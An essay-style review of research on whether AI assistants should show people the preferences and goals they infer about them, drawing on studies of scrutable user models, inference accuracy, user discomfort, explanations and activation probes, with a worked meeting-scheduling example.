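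Giving reasons may also help, if the assistant keeps them separate from the person's own words. In the experiment on standardised tests, arguments influenced people less when presented as a list than as suggestions in their own essay. But a reason such as "because you like afternoon meetings" may persuade someone that they do. The assistant could also offer less finished help. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people's writing moved closer to the AI's when it gave them a full answer than when it gave them a partial suggestion to build on. But the full answers came in an analytical task and the partial suggestions in a creative one, so the tasks may explain the difference.

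Naaman turns to AI for writing only after putting down some thoughts. This probably reduces the AI's influence but doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. They were judging faces rather than deciding what they wanted, and someone with no preference yet may be even easier to sway.

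Developers can also measure an assistant's influence by randomly varying what it proposes, as in the example of two and four o'clock. If people mostly accept whatever it proposes first, developers shouldn't train the assistant to treat acceptance as a sign of what people prefer.

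## Should a system show what it infers, so that people can correct it?

Treating acceptance as preference can introduce errors into an assistant's user model as well as its training. If the assistant usually suggests nine o'clock for meetings and the person usually accepts, it may record that they "prefer mornings" and suggest nine for Thursday's budget meeting. The person can move that meeting to two, but if they never see the inference, they can't correct it, and the assistant will probably suggest nine again next week.

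Since the 1990s, some researchers have argued that systems should show people such provisional inferences and let people correct them.

### Scrutable user models

Judy Kay of the University of Sydney designed user models that their owners could open and check. Kay (1994), in *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling*, describes two programs that used this design, a film recommender and a set of coaches that taught people more about their text editor. Viewing tools helped users make sure that their models were correct. In experiments, Kay found an association between the user model and learning more about the editor, but this does not show that people learned more because they could see the model.

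Kay calls a model scrutable if its owner can see both what it contains and how it reached its conclusions. In an example from *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001), Jane reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why it gives her stories about Flipper films. She may have rated several of the films highly, or ordered some from an online service that passed on the information. A system that stores only "likes Flipper films: high" can't explain this. Kay's models therefore also record where each piece of information came from and how the system interprets it.

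Kay gives the feeling of control as the strongest reason for scrutability. That seems too weak by itself, since people in Bhat and colleagues' writing study felt in control while the suggestions were steering them. It matters more whether people can find the errors and whether fixing them changes anything.

Some teaching programs let students see the program's model of what they know, called an "open learner model." The simplest display is a skillometer, which shows the student's progress on each skill against a standard set by the program. Kay's *Learner Control* (2001) calls it a good first step but notes that it gives only limited access. It belongs to a single program and has to fit in a small part of the screen. A fuller display would need an overview, a way to look at details, and explanations of its vocabulary. For example, a student can't correct the entry "minuend" without knowing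 that it means the number from which another is subtracted. Kay also suggests letting students experiment with the model and easily undo their changes. A student could change it to describe someone far more knowledgeable, then watch how the teaching changes.

Such displays are hard to design because of two conflicts that Tanimoto (2005) describes in *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models*. Showing more of the model can make it harder to understand, and letting students change it can make it less valid. A student who raises their own score for subtraction hasn't become better at subtracting. People usually have more authority over their preferences, such as whether they like morning meetings, than over their skills. But someone may sincerely say that they like mornings and then refuse every morning meeting. A model that records where its evidence came from, as Kay's did, can store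 both the statement and the refusals without letting either overwrite the other.

The early work offers good designs and sensible reasons for them, but little evidence about their results. In 2001, Kay still listed evaluating learner-controlled systems as an open problem.

### The argument and what it assumes

The case for showing inferences has five premises:

1. A system's inferences about a person are often wrong.
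2. The person has evidence that the system lacks.
3. Correcting an inference repairs many later outputs.
4. The correction takes effect.
5. Showing inferences costs less than the errors it prevents.

Suppose an assistant has recorded that a person "prefers mornings" and will use that entry to arrange 40 more meetings this year. If the person moves the budget meeting to two o'clock, that fixes only one meeting. The assistant might learn something from the change, but it can't tell whether the person dislikes all morning meetings, dislikes them only on Thursdays, or had a dentist's appointment. If the person instead changes the entry to "keeps mornings free for writing", the correction can improve all 40 meetings. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of loop, in which the person corrects the system's interpretation and the system applies the correction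 to later outputs.

A bad correction can affect as many later decisions as a good one. If the person is annoyed about Thursday's meeting and changes the entry to "prefers afternoons", when they only wanted to avoid nine o'clock, the assistant may schedule other meetings at the wrong times too. Asking how widely the correction should apply would help, since "not this Thursday", "not before ten" and "never in the morning" are all reasonable explanations for moving the same meeting.

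### How often are the inferences wrong?

About a quarter of the propositions in Shaikh and colleagues' email study were false, and later studies have found similar rates for more ambitious inferences. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's life goals from a week of screenshots. Their system, Tempo, groups what someone does on a computer into actions, then recurring activities, then "strivings", a psychologist's term for things a person keeps working toward. The first author had watched classical music videos, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news. Tempo grouped these as managing homesickness and cultural identity, and inferred a striving to preserve family connections while living abroad.

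Fourteen people used Tempo for the week and then rated its inferences on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave 80% of the strivings an accuracy rating of at least 1. The figure was 79% for both of two simpler versions, one without a questionnaire about the person's circumstances and one that also lacked the intermediate steps. The questionnaire made more difference when people rated whether a striving reflected their priorities, with 87% of ratings positive with it and 73% without it. It also led to some confident mistakes, and one participant had to point out that they were not moving into software engineering.

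These ratings may be too generous. Psychologists have found that people often accept vague descriptions of personality as uniquely true of themselves, a tendency called the Barnum effect. Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because the strivings felt validating. The researchers suggest the Barnum effect as a possible explanation but didn't measure it. If people accepted every true inference and half of the false ones, an acceptance rate of 80% would mean that only 60% of the inferences were true.

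A future study could mix in strivings inferred from a stranger's computer and count how many of those people accept. Until someone does this, the 80% figure is better evidence that people find the descriptions agreeable than that they are right. This problem should be smaller for "prefers meetings before noon", which the person can check against last month's calendar, than for "seeks meaningful collaboration", which almost anyone would accept.

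Being watched can also change how people behave, and therefore the evidence a system has about them. One Tempo participant worked harder than usual during the week, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. A system could correctly infer a goal from such behaviour and still describe the person the participant wanted to appear to be. Some participants said their awareness of the recording faded over the week.

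### What people can correct

People often know things that explain their behaviour better than the record does. Tempo linked a set of the first author's workplace messages to a striving for social capital and professional visibility, but the first author knew that the messages were about ethics paperwork and coordinating a paper. Removing the mistaken activity made Tempo reassign the messages to research and merge two strivings into one.

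In *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described their day to a voice assistant that was looking for good times to suggest a walk. The system turned each account into a graph of events, places and free time. The researchers showed participants this graph, along with a diagram of the conversation's logic and a short written summary, and asked them to look for mistakes.

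People found many mistakes in the graph. It treated "office" and "workplace" as different places, and split one person's user study into four unrelated events. It moved another person's walk from after dinner to before it. It also listed two to six o'clock as free for someone who had said they would start studying at two. The researchers divided the interviews into 221 statements, of which 20 concerned missing information, 20 the wrong order and 16 the wrong time. These figures count remarks, so they don't measure what share of the graph was wrong or how many people noticed each kind of mistake.

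Some corrections concerned things that even an accurate timetable would not show. For example, participants rejected walks at times when they were free but expected to be tired. Similarly, the assistant arranging the budget meeting may correctly identify the hour at nine as free but miss that the person needs it to recover from the school run.

But people who can tell that an inference is wrong may not know what should replace it. One Tempo participant said that even when a goal was wrong, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and wanted the system to offer some alternatives. Someone with no formed preference about meeting times can still know that "prefers mornings" is wrong. A display that makes them choose between "mornings" and "afternoons" would record a preference they don't have, so it also needs to offer "no preference" and "not sure yet".

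Showing people an inference may also influence their preferences. A person who reads "you prefer mornings" every week may come to agree, just as a suggested sentence can shift a writer's opinion. Offering several alternatives reduces the pressure toward one answer but still limits what the person considers. None of the 2026 studies tested whether seeing an inference made people more likely to act on it later.

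### When an inference is right but unwelcome

An unwelcome inference can be accurate, though the argument so far treats it as a mistake to fix. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to inferences from their own ChatGPT conversations and found that many of the uncomfortable ones were accurate.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool based on the general user model that Shaikh and colleagues developed. The tool made inferences about each person's identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each of these six categories, the participant chose one inference and the tool added the one it scored as most sensitive among the rest. Participants rated the resulting 215 inferences (one was missing) from 1 to 5 for accuracy, comfort and several other qualities.

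They rated 77.2% as accurate, meaning 4 or 5. Most reactions were calm, and the average comfort rating was 3.97. But 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The researchers describe two groups of uncomfortable inferences:

| Group | Inferences | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation: inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 (10.2%) | The tool took a detail from a job advert to be true of the person who pasted it | Correct or withdraw it |
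| Exposure: accurate and uncomfortable | 15 (7.0%) | The tool inferred something about gender identity from a question about legal records | Restrict its use, or don't infer it |

People were much more likely to be uncomfortable with inferences they rated inaccurate (22 of 34, or 65%) than with those they rated accurate (15 of 166, or 9%). But of the 37 inferences that made people uncomfortable, 15 (41%) were rated accurate, so better inference alone would leave much of the discomfort.

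Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them, giving these an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for intrusive inferences that didn't. They thought another 23 accurate inferences weren't useful enough to justify the system knowing them. One person accepted an inference about how they planned things but couldn't see why ChatGPT would need it.

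The percentages would probably be lower for an ordinary user model, because the tool selected sensitive inferences. The participants were also mostly young and familiar with AI. But the difference between the two groups matters regardless of how common they are. Suppose the assistant infers from pharmacy emails that someone prefers mornings because a medicine makes them tired after lunch. They can correct this if it is wrong, but if it is right, they may want the assistant to use it for scheduling and never mention it to a colleague, or they may not want the assistant to draw conclusions about their health at all.

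People's comfort also depends on who uses the information. Participants' average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve their conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for them. A single switch for all uses would therefore be too crude, since someone may be happy for the assistant to use "prefers mornings" when it writes to a colleague but not for an outside booking service to use it when setting a price.

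Displaying inferences may itself do harm by confronting people with things they would rather not see. An inference about perseverance under strain upset one participant because it brought back a difficult time of caring for someone while studying. Hiding the inference would have spared them that, but the system could still have used it. The display also needs protection. Sapkota and colleagues point out that a summary of someone's goals may be more sensitive than any screenshot behind it, and recommend guarding it like a password. On a family computer, a page listing "is looking for another job" could do more damage than the scattered searches that led to it.

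### From what the system sensed to what it inferred

Showing the evidence for an inference doesn't always explain it. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), 16 people explored a public dashboard about fatal police use of force with an assistant called SpotMe. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe used the last 30 seconds of their screen activity, speech, mouse movements and typing to decide whether to stay silent, offer help or help directly. An audit panel listed what SpotMe had detected from each source, what it inferred the person was doing, and why it had acted or stayed silent.

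Fifteen of the 16 participants found this information easy to make sense of, and all 16 said it helped them understand why SpotMe stepped in. But the panel showed only the clicks and the conclusion, not how SpotMe got from one to the other, and five participants questioned that step. One read that their behaviour was a sign of possible confusion, asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" and wondered whether SpotMe had timed their clicks or judged whether the cursor was moving calmly.

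For the budget meeting, "prefers mornings, based on your calendar" doesn't explain how the assistant inferred the preference from the calendar. "Prefers mornings, because you accepted eight of the ten morning times I suggested" is better, since the person can see the reasoning and object to it. For example, they may notice that the assistant never suggested an afternoon.

Tempo's intermediate steps seem to help in this way. In a layered view, participants could open a striving to see the activities behind it, then the actions behind those and finally the screenshots. In a simpler view, they saw only strivings and screenshots. 93% of participants agreed that the layered view was transparent enough, compared with 43% for the simpler view. All of them found the layered evidence useful, compared with 71% for the screenshots alone. The comparison is confounded because the two views showed strivings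 from different versions of Tempo, and the version used in the simpler view tended to produce a less representative set. Two people preferred the simpler view, one because it took fewer clicks.

SpotMe's panel also shows the value of recording decisions to do nothing, as Ferreira proposed. Before seeing the panel, some participants had taken SpotMe's silence for a delay or thought it was waiting for a question. Afterwards, all 16 said that seeing these decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked. One participant understood that it had stayed quiet because they had found what they needed, but would still have liked it to confirm that they were in the right place.

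### Does the explanation match the computation?

A model's written explanation of an inference can be wrong about how the system reached its decision. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI tool that screens job applications. The tool may write that a candidate shows "limited leadership potential" when its decision depended on a gap in their career or the prestige of their university. Language models learn to produce plausible text, and a plausible reason need not be the one that affected the result. SpotMe's panel has the same limitation, because it presents a justification for each decision and doesn't trace the model's internal processing.

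The inferences shown may also come from a different system than the one the person uses. Monteiro and colleagues' tool showed what a language model could infer from someone's ChatGPT history. The researchers couldn't determine whether ChatGPT had made or used the same inferences, and correcting an entry in the tool wouldn't have changed ChatGPT.

Even when an assistant uses a written user model, it has other sources of information about the person. If the person deletes "prefers mornings", the assistant may still have access to their calendar, which shows meetings at nine all month, and suggest nine for the same reason as before. It can do this without writing the inference down, because a language model represents what it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations, which can contain information about the user that appears in no summary.

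Researchers can partly read these numbers with a probe, a small model trained to detect one attribute. If **a** is the list of activations at some point in the network, a simple probe learns weights **w** and a constant b, and estimates

P(attribute | **a**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **a** + b)))

If the score **w** · **a** + b is 1.4, the probe gives a probability of about 80% that the attribute is present. Steering uses the same direction, **w**, to change the model's behaviour. Subtracting a multiple of **w** from **a** lowers the score, and at a score of −1.4, the probe gives a probability of about 20%. The model then continues from the altered activations, which may change its reply.

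TalkTuner, a dashboard from 2024, made these methods available to ordinary users. According to Huang and colleagues, people could see how the model represented their demographic attributes and change that representation directly. They report that the dashboard improved transparency and the user's experience.

Latent Mirror, which Huang and colleagues propose but haven't built, would extend this to inferences about a person's habits, goals and other personal details. In their example, someone notices that an assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes and shorter walks. Latent Mirror would look for features inside the model that are active in these replies, and might interpret them as a sign that the model has inferred a chronic illness. It would also find the passages that led to the inference, such as one where the person mentioned a symptom once. The person could then suppress the features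 and see whether the recipes change.

That last step is the most useful part of the proposal, because a probe can show that information is present without showing that it affects anything. If the assistant still suggests nine o'clock after someone suppresses "prefers mornings", the suggestion probably has another cause, such as the colleague's only free hour. Kay suggested the same kind of experiment for students. It doesn't always require access to the model's internals. An assistant can run the request twice, with and without a written entry, and report that without the entry it would have suggested two o'clock.

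The methods aren't reliable enough yet. Not every attribute corresponds to a single direction in the activations, and steering can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the attribute. Some newer methods use a second model to translate activations into ordinary sentences, but that model may add details that the activations don't support. A person who uses Latent Mirror instead of a written summary could therefore still be misled.

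### Do corrections take effect?

In SpotMe, disagreeing with the audit panel did not change the system's behaviour. Participants had to use separate controls to limit what SpotMe sensed, how far it could intervene and what kinds of help it could give. One participant wanted to tell it "Don't stay silent next time" directly from the panel. Another objected when a complaint they had meant for only one occasion seemed to affect a later decision. A good display should therefore let people criticise one decision without changing the rule for later ones, and make it clear when they are changing that rule.

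Some changes are easier to guarantee than others. When a participant turned off SpotMe's microphone, the software removed speech from what the model received. When they required it to ask before helping, the software checked every decision against that limit. An assistant can also enforce "never book before ten" by blocking earlier bookings. Software can't check "Mornings are fine for short calls with people I like" this way, so the model has to interpret it correctly each time.

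Tempo combines these methods to protect corrections. It marks a goal that the person has edited, tells the model to respect it in later inferences and blocks automatic changes to its wording. This prevents the system from quietly restoring the old goal, but it doesn't show that an assistant would act on the new one. Sapkota and colleagues held only one editing session with each person, so they couldn't test whether corrections improved the inferences over several weeks.

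Some evidence suggests that a correct model isn't enough. In the routine study, one participant who looked at the system's internal instructions thought they captured the situation better than the conversation had. The assistant had asked this participant the same question roughly three times after the participant had already given a fixed schedule. Li, Chen and colleagues saw the same gap between internal model and conversation in their assistants.

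A correction can also become a problem if it stays in force after the person's goals change. If someone writes "keeps mornings free for writing" and finishes their book in June, a rule that protects their exact words will still keep those mornings empty. Tempo's designers suggest asking people to revisit old goals and flagging behaviour that no longer fits those goals.

### Keeping the effort down

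A user model may contain hundreds of inferences, most of them trivial. To decide which are worth showing, let p be the probability that an inference is wrong, d the chance that the person notices and fixes the error, and r the chance that they spoil an inference that was right. Let e be the chance that the system follows the change, n the number of later outputs that depend on it, h the harm from each wrong output and c the cost of reading the entry. Showing the inference is worthwhile if

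e · n · h · [p · d − (1 − p) · r] > c

Suppose 20% of inferences are wrong, and people correct 60% of those but wrongly change 5% of the correct ones. The system follows 90% of changes, a wrong output wastes two minutes, and an entry takes half a minute to read. Showing an inference then saves about 0.14 minutes for each output that depends on it, which outweighs the reading time if there are four or more such outputs. "Prefers mornings", which affects 40 meetings, is well worth showing. An inference that someone once wanted a hotel with parking probably isn't. Reading 500 entries would take more than four hours.

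The benefit also depends heavily on people reading critically. If vague or flattering descriptions reduce the share of errors people fix from 60% to 20%, the bracketed term in the formula falls to zero, and showing the inference has no benefit, however many outputs depend on it.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues think it is impractical to expect ordinary users to maintain a graph of their routines. They recommend short spoken checks, such as asking whether the person usually walks to the station around eight. Answering takes little effort, but people may say yes to anything that sounds roughly right. Sapkota and colleagues suggest showing inferences only when the system is uncertain or a person's goals conflict. That would save time, but it would hide mistakes that the system makes confidently.

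An assistant could also explain an inference when using it. For example, it could write "Nine o'clock because you seem to prefer mornings" under a suggested meeting time. The note takes a second or two to read, comes when the person is already thinking about the meeting, and appears only for inferences that affect something. Too many notes would tire people just as too many requests for approval do, so the assistant should probably stop repeating one that the person has confirmed.

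People may also put effort into managing the evidence a system uses. After learning what SpotMe sensed, one user began highlighting text on purpose so that the system would detect it. Another expected to have to click and scroll more deliberately with the microphone off, and found the idea tiring. If people have to act for the system's benefit all day, a transparent user model could take more work than a hidden one. Letting them tell the system what they want would often be easier.

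### What a useful display contains

These studies suggest five parts for a display. Here is how they might look for the morning meetings:

| Part | What the person sees | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The inference | "You prefer meetings before noon." | A specific claim is easier to reject than a vague one |
| Its evidence | "You accepted eight of ten morning times. I never suggested an afternoon." | The person can check the step from behaviour to preference |
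| Its confidence | "This is a guess from one month of meetings." | The person can tell a weak inference from a well-supported one |
| Its effect | "Without it, I would have suggested two o'clock." | The person can judge whether it is worth correcting |
| Its controls | Change it, limit where it applies, stop using it, or set an end date | Wrong inferences need correcting, while accurate ones may need restricting |

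The system should express its confidence in words or counts unless the developer has checked its numerical estimates. A figure like "87%" looks informative but may mean very little, as with Shaikh and colleagues' ratings.

Forbidding an inference is harder than deleting it. The system may make a deleted inference again from the same emails, so it has to store a list of what it must not infer. For a sensitive subject, that list would reveal what the person wanted to hide, so a broad rule such as "make no inferences about my health" is safer than "do not infer that I have diabetes".

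Few systems seem to both infer intent from behaviour and keep a lasting record of what the user wants that people can inspect and change. Ram and colleagues found this combination to be rare when they reviewed 198 papers, published between 2016 and August 2026, about AI tools for open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design. They classified how each system treats the user's intent, including who shaped it, how long it lasts and how committed the system assumes the user is to it. Many of the systems keep some record of what the user wants, and some let people revise it.

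The review doesn't give exact counts for these gaps and leaves out tools for monitoring, configuration and analysis, so we can't use it to estimate how common such displays are in email assistants or chatbot memories. It is still fairly good evidence that designers have given more attention to inferring what people want than to showing them those inferences.

Ram and colleagues also found that systems seldom record whether an idea came from the user or the system. Without that record, people may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. The entry "wants to meet on Thursday" could mean that the person asked for a meeting, or that they accepted a draft reply beginning "Thursday works". The assistant should treat these cases differently, but the person may not remember which one happened, and the assistant may have no record of it.

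Almost none of the systems distinguished a tentative wish from a firm commitment. If someone thinking aloud says that mornings "might be better", the assistant could schedule every meeting for the next month at nine. Even if it interpreted the words correctly and with high confidence, it would still need to record separately that the person hasn't decided, so that it suggests mornings now and then without treating them as a rule.
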